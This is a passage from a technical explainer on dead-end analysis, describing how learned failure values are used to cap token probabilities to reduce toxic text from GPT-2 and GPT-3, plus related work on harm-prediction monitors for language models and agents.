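Ju and colleagues apply CVaR to the uncertainty about p instead. They train several networks to predict whether a walking robot will stay up, and average the most pessimistic predictions. If nine out of ten networks estimate a risk of 0.02 and the tenth estimates 0.9, the mean is 0.108, but the average of the two highest is 0.46. If all ten estimated 0.108, both averages would be 0.108. Unlike the mean, this CVaR therefore reflects how much the networks disagree. In tests on unfamiliar terrain, the combined estimate of safety dropped before the robot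 fell, and the networks disagreed more.

Predicting 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to intervene too often, which reduced the robot's reward and sometimes made it fall more often.

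## How has the method been used to steer language models away from harmful text?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one token to add to the text. In *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (2023), Cao, Fatemi and colleagues treated this as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. Failure is a finished text that is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. A dead-end is an unfinished text that will turn out toxic however it continues.

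### Are there dead-ends in text?

Which texts count as dead-ends depends on how harm is defined. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever tokens follow. On that assumption, a text that already contains a threat is a dead-end, but a text that isn't yet harmful can't be one, because the model could end it there. The exact Q_D∗ would therefore only show whether the text is already harmful, with no advance warning. If later words can make earlier ones harmless, for example by revealing that the threat was a quotation, dead-ends are even rarer.

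In practice, an unfinished text is dangerous because of what the model is likely to write next. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, point out that a model can't take back a token and that it tends to continue unsafely after an unsafe beginning. They propose letting the model discard the unsafe beginning and start again.

An example from Cao and colleagues' study shows that a toxic continuation can be likely but far from certain. Given a prompt about a taxi driver yelling as he drives off, GPT-2 XL wrote a death threat, which an automatic toxicity scorer rated at 96%. When the researchers let GPT-2 XL write "I'm going to" and then switched on their method, the result scored 5%. When they switched it on after "I'm going to kill", the result scored 44%, because the next word was "something".

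### A security condition for uncertain harm

To cover such cases, Cao and colleagues define a β-dead-end as a state from which the text will end up toxic with probability at least β. This probability includes the randomness in choosing tokens and any doubt about whether the finished text counts as toxic. The security condition becomes

if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − βλ,

where P_D now counts β-dead-ends and F_D counts endings that are toxic with probability above β. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so P_D + F_D is always 0 or 1. A token that leads to a β-dead-end with β = 0.8 may therefore have a probability of at most 0.2.

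According to the paper's first theorem, the security cap, π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D∗(s, a), enforces this condition for every λ and β. This is true if even the safest continuation of a β-dead-end fails with probability β. It isn't true if β also counts failures caused by the model's own random choices, because Q_D∗ is the value when the model picks the safest token at every later step. Suppose a model would finish some text toxically 80% of the time, although a harmless ending exists. The exact Q_D∗ is 0, so the cap is 1, but the condition requires a cap of 0.2.

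The policy's own failure value, Q_D^π, is −0.8 here, which gives the right cap. Cao and colleagues use Q_D^π, but they chose it because of a problem in training.

### Training the value function

The maximum in the Q-learning update doesn't work well here. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the training data contain almost none of them after any particular text, so at least one untried token nearly always keeps the maximum close to 0. The researchers therefore update towards the token that actually came next in the data, a′, with no discount:

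target = r_D + Q_D(s′, a′), with Q_D(s′, a′) clipped to between −1 and 0.

This update is called SARSA, and it learns the failure value of whatever policy wrote the data.

The failure signal was a reward of −1, given when a toxicity classifier gave a finished text a probability above 0.5 of being toxic. This cutoff loses little information, because over 96% of the classifier's scores were above 0.9 or below 0.1. To build the training data, the researchers took the first 11 tokens of comments from a news-comment platform and had a language model write ten continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. They kept only the most toxic and the least toxic continuations, which gave 312,000 texts.

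That selection supplies plenty of failures, but it also changes how often they appear. If 5% of a prompt's continuations are toxic, the worst of ten is toxic 40% of the time and the best almost never, so about 20% of the selected continuations are toxic. If 90% are toxic, the worst of ten is nearly always toxic and the best is toxic 35% of the time, so the selected share is about 67%. A network that fitted these data perfectly would overstate small risks and understate large ones. For the second prompt, 1 + Q_D would be 0.33 instead of 0.1.

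### Capping the tokens

The researchers strengthen the cap with an adjustable setting, ε:

cap = (1 + Q_D − ε) / (1 − ε), or 0 if this is negative.

Setting ε to 0 gives the ordinary cap. With ε = 0.3, the rule also forbids any token with a value below −0.7, so it combines a cap with a threshold. The table shows the calculation for three tokens with ε = 0.3, including the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

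| Token | Model's probability | Q_D | Cap | After capping | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling lifts the first token well above its cap, so the capped model no longer satisfies the inequality in the theorem.

The caps are also weak when there are many actions, as with the 25 treatments in intensive care, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger. If 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.05 and a 90% risk, the ordinary caps of 0.1 change nothing, but setting the threshold ε to 0.3 forbids all 20.

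When the threshold rules out a token, there must be others left to choose from. A common sampling method considers only the smallest set of tokens that covers, say, 90% of the probability. That set is often a handful of synonyms, which may all be dangerous. The researchers therefore sampled from a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

### Results in 2023

Cao and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from the web. For each of 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 XL wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a widely used automatic scorer separate from the training classifier, rated them. The table shows how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations was rated toxic.

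| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 83.2% | 32.3% |
| PPLM (shifts the model's internal state) | 78.0% | 22.2% |
| Banned-word list | 76.8% | 27.0% |
| Self-debiasing | 58.7% | 11.5% |
| Further training on filtered text | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| Test-time filter | 32.2% | 5.3% |
| Caps, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% |
| Caps, ε = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% |
| Caps, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% |
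| Caps, ε = 0.4, plus test-time filter | 4.6% | 0.6% |

Self-debiasing prompts the model to be toxic, then lowers the probability of the tokens that this prompt makes more likely. The test-time filter generates up to four complete continuations and keeps the first with a very low toxicity score, or the least toxic if none passes. The filter did better than the caps alone on non-toxic prompts, even at ε = 0.4. Combining the filter with the caps worked best, which makes sense because the caps act during generation and the filter checks the finished text.

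A second test used 1,225 prompts that reliably lead models to produce toxic text. It also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Setting | GPT-2 XL, toxic | GPT-2 XL, perplexity | GPT-3, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 61.1% | 17.5 | 53.8% |
| ε = 0 | 30.8% | 17.4 | 20.8% |
| ε = 0.2 | 16.3% | 18.5 | 9.7% |
| ε = 0.3 | 10.1% | 21.6 | 4.9% |

Self-debiasing had a perplexity of 21.4, about the same as ε = 0.3, but left 29.5% of continuations toxic. The perplexity figures come from Wikipedia articles, where few tokens are risky, so they may understate how much the caps disturb a text that starts out hostile. The paper also gives no perplexity figure for ε = 0.4, the setting used for its main result, the fall from 83.2% to 18.5%.

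The guarantee doesn't cover this second test, because the researchers searched for the most probable text instead of sampling tokens at random. The program therefore chose each token with certainty, whatever its cap. The caps helped by changing which tokens ranked highest. That may be why ε = 0 already halved the toxicity, since a cap affects probable tokens most.

Human raters saw a smaller difference than the automatic scorer did. For 150 of these prompts, they compared continuations produced using the caps at ε = 0.3 with those from self-debiasing. They judged the capped text less toxic in 40 cases and more toxic in 23, with 87 ties. They rated grammar and coherence about equal.

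The classifier's gaps limited the results. Only 0.3% of its training comments were threats, and with ε = 0, the share of GPT-3's continuations containing a threat fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 15.3%.

### One value model for several language models

The GPT-3 results are also the evidence that one value model can be used with several language models. The value network was a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on text generated by GPT-2 XL, and was then used to steer GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The method needs only token probabilities, so it worked through OpenAI's public interface, which supplied the 100 most probable tokens at each step. The value model and the language model must share a vocabulary because each value is assigned to a particular token.

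The values still reflect GPT-2 XL's behaviour. If GPT-2 XL would finish some text toxically 30% of the time and GPT-3 would do so 60% of the time, the cap is 0.7, whereas GPT-3's own risk would give 0.4. Even so, toxicity fell substantially in 2023, but both models are far weaker than current ones, and 20 tokens is very short. Longer answers leave more room for a model's behaviour to diverge from that of the model that supplied the data.

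### Later methods for text

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) groups the 2023 study with other methods that use learned reward models to guide the choice of tokens. Several recent methods also learn a value for eventual harm. Those described below resemble the dead-end construction, but none combines a reward of −1 at failure, no discount and caps on each action.

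*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using this method. Its value is the probability that the unmodified model will finish the text safely, which equals 1 + Q_D^π. A small network learns to estimate this value by supervised learning, from the model's internal state and a label for each finished response. At each step, the program rejects any token whose value is below a threshold c and draws again. If every draw fails, it uses the drawn token with the highest value.

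With exact values, they can limit how often the filter interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. Let p be the model's probability of answering a prompt safely. Among responses whose value ever falls below c, at most a fraction c end safely, because that is what the value means. The safe ones therefore make up at most c / (1 − c) times the harmful ones, and harmful responses have a total probability of only 1 − p. The share of safe responses affected is then at most

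c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p.

The bound is 11% when p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, and under 3% when p = 0.9 and c = 0.2. Learned values can violate this bound, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using safe responses held back from training.

On one set of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 76% to 93.5%. A rival method that makes safer tokens more likely, without forbidding any, reached 79.5% with the same value estimates. But the same Llama model labelled the training responses and judged the final ones, so the filter could have scored higher by learning that model's mistakes.

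Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, borrow the safety margin from robotics. Their margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, according to a classifier trained on tweets. A network learns to predict the lowest margin the text will reach if the language model always picks its most probable token. The network is trained with a discounted Bellman equation, so its values aren't probabilities. A value of zero or less means that this language model will produce offensive text unless something intervenes, though other continuations may be inoffensive.

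The warning came 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. For Llama 2, it caught 98% of unsafe responses but also flagged 25% of safe ones. If 14% of responses are unsafe, as on one of the test sets, about six in ten warnings would be false. The method then nudges the model's internal state towards higher values, which made between 54% and 85% of otherwise unsafe responses safe, depending on the model, again according to the classifier that defined the margin. Some of the resulting text made little sense, such as a continuation that asked the reader to imagine being a 5,000-millimetre snowstorm.

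*ForeSight* (2026) tries to predict harm even earlier, from the model's internal state after the first token. It estimates how the response will turn out if the model behaves as usual, so the estimate is closer to Q_D^π than to Q_D∗.

### Agents that act in the world

Dead-ends in the strict sense are easier to find when a language model takes actions as well as writing text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether the agent can undo them, compensate for them, or do neither. An action that it can neither undo nor compensate for has a permanent effect, but creates a dead-end only if that effect makes failure certain. The paper doesn't learn a value function to identify these dead-ends.

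Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, do learn one. In their shopping task, an agent can remove at most five items from a cart before checkout and must get the total below $50. Suppose the cart holds five items at $20 and three at $16. Removing the five $20 items leaves $48. If the agent removes a $16 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $52, so it is in a dead-end with four removals left.

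The ReGuard system learns a value for how far the agent will stay from failure if it does everything possible to avoid it. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, as in a dead-end. But ReGuard learns this value from a margin and a discounted equation, and it switches to a fallback policy when the value is too low instead of capping action probabilities.

ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting positions, as did GPT-4o without extra training. In a simulated driving task, ReGuard reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, reached the goal in 40%. ReGuard still missed 44% of the actions from which its fallback policy couldn't recover, because it overestimated that policy's ability.

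The driving task also shows why a monitor has to predict crashes more than one step ahead. Pandya and colleagues trained a second monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a separate recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because the warning often came too late to steer away.

One way to remove dead-ends is to let the agent stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives agents an extra action that ends the task. If quitting always counts as safe, every state has an exit and no state is a dead-end. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that hasn't yet sent an email, but not for one steering a car. In Pandya and colleagues' tests, the next-step monitor had the lowest failure rate when its only response was to stop, because the simulation ended before the car could hit anything.
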